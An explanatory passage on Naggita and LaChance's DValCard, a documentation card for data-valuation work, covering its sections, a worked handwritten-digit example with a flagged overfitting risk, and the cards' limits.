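Naggita and LaChance propose a short document called a DValCard to record what a team did. It has six parts: an introduction, a flowchart of the system, the data being valued, the valuation method, the results, and a statement of ethical issues and recommendations. The method section covers the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the evaluation data, which are the main components of the utility function.

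Their worked example values 1,600 handwritten digits for a logistic regression, using 400 others as evaluation data, and keeps the 80% with the highest values. The card reports that the digits 3, 4, 5 and 6 were over-represented among the discarded examples and that accuracy fell after the selection. It therefore warns against using these values to choose a subset. The flowchart also shows that the same 400 digits were used both to calculate the values and to test the models trained on the selection. If accuracy had risen, a reader could have seen from the card that the gain might be due to overfitting.

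Naggita and LaChance leave testing the cards in practice to others. A card can't make a value more accurate, and an analyst can fill one in after trying many utilities and keeping the most convenient one. For an expert-annotated dev set, it would help to add to the card who labelled the examples, how often the annotators disagreed, how the team chose the cases and searched for duplicates, and which labels it used for scoring, for setting the cut-off and for the final test.
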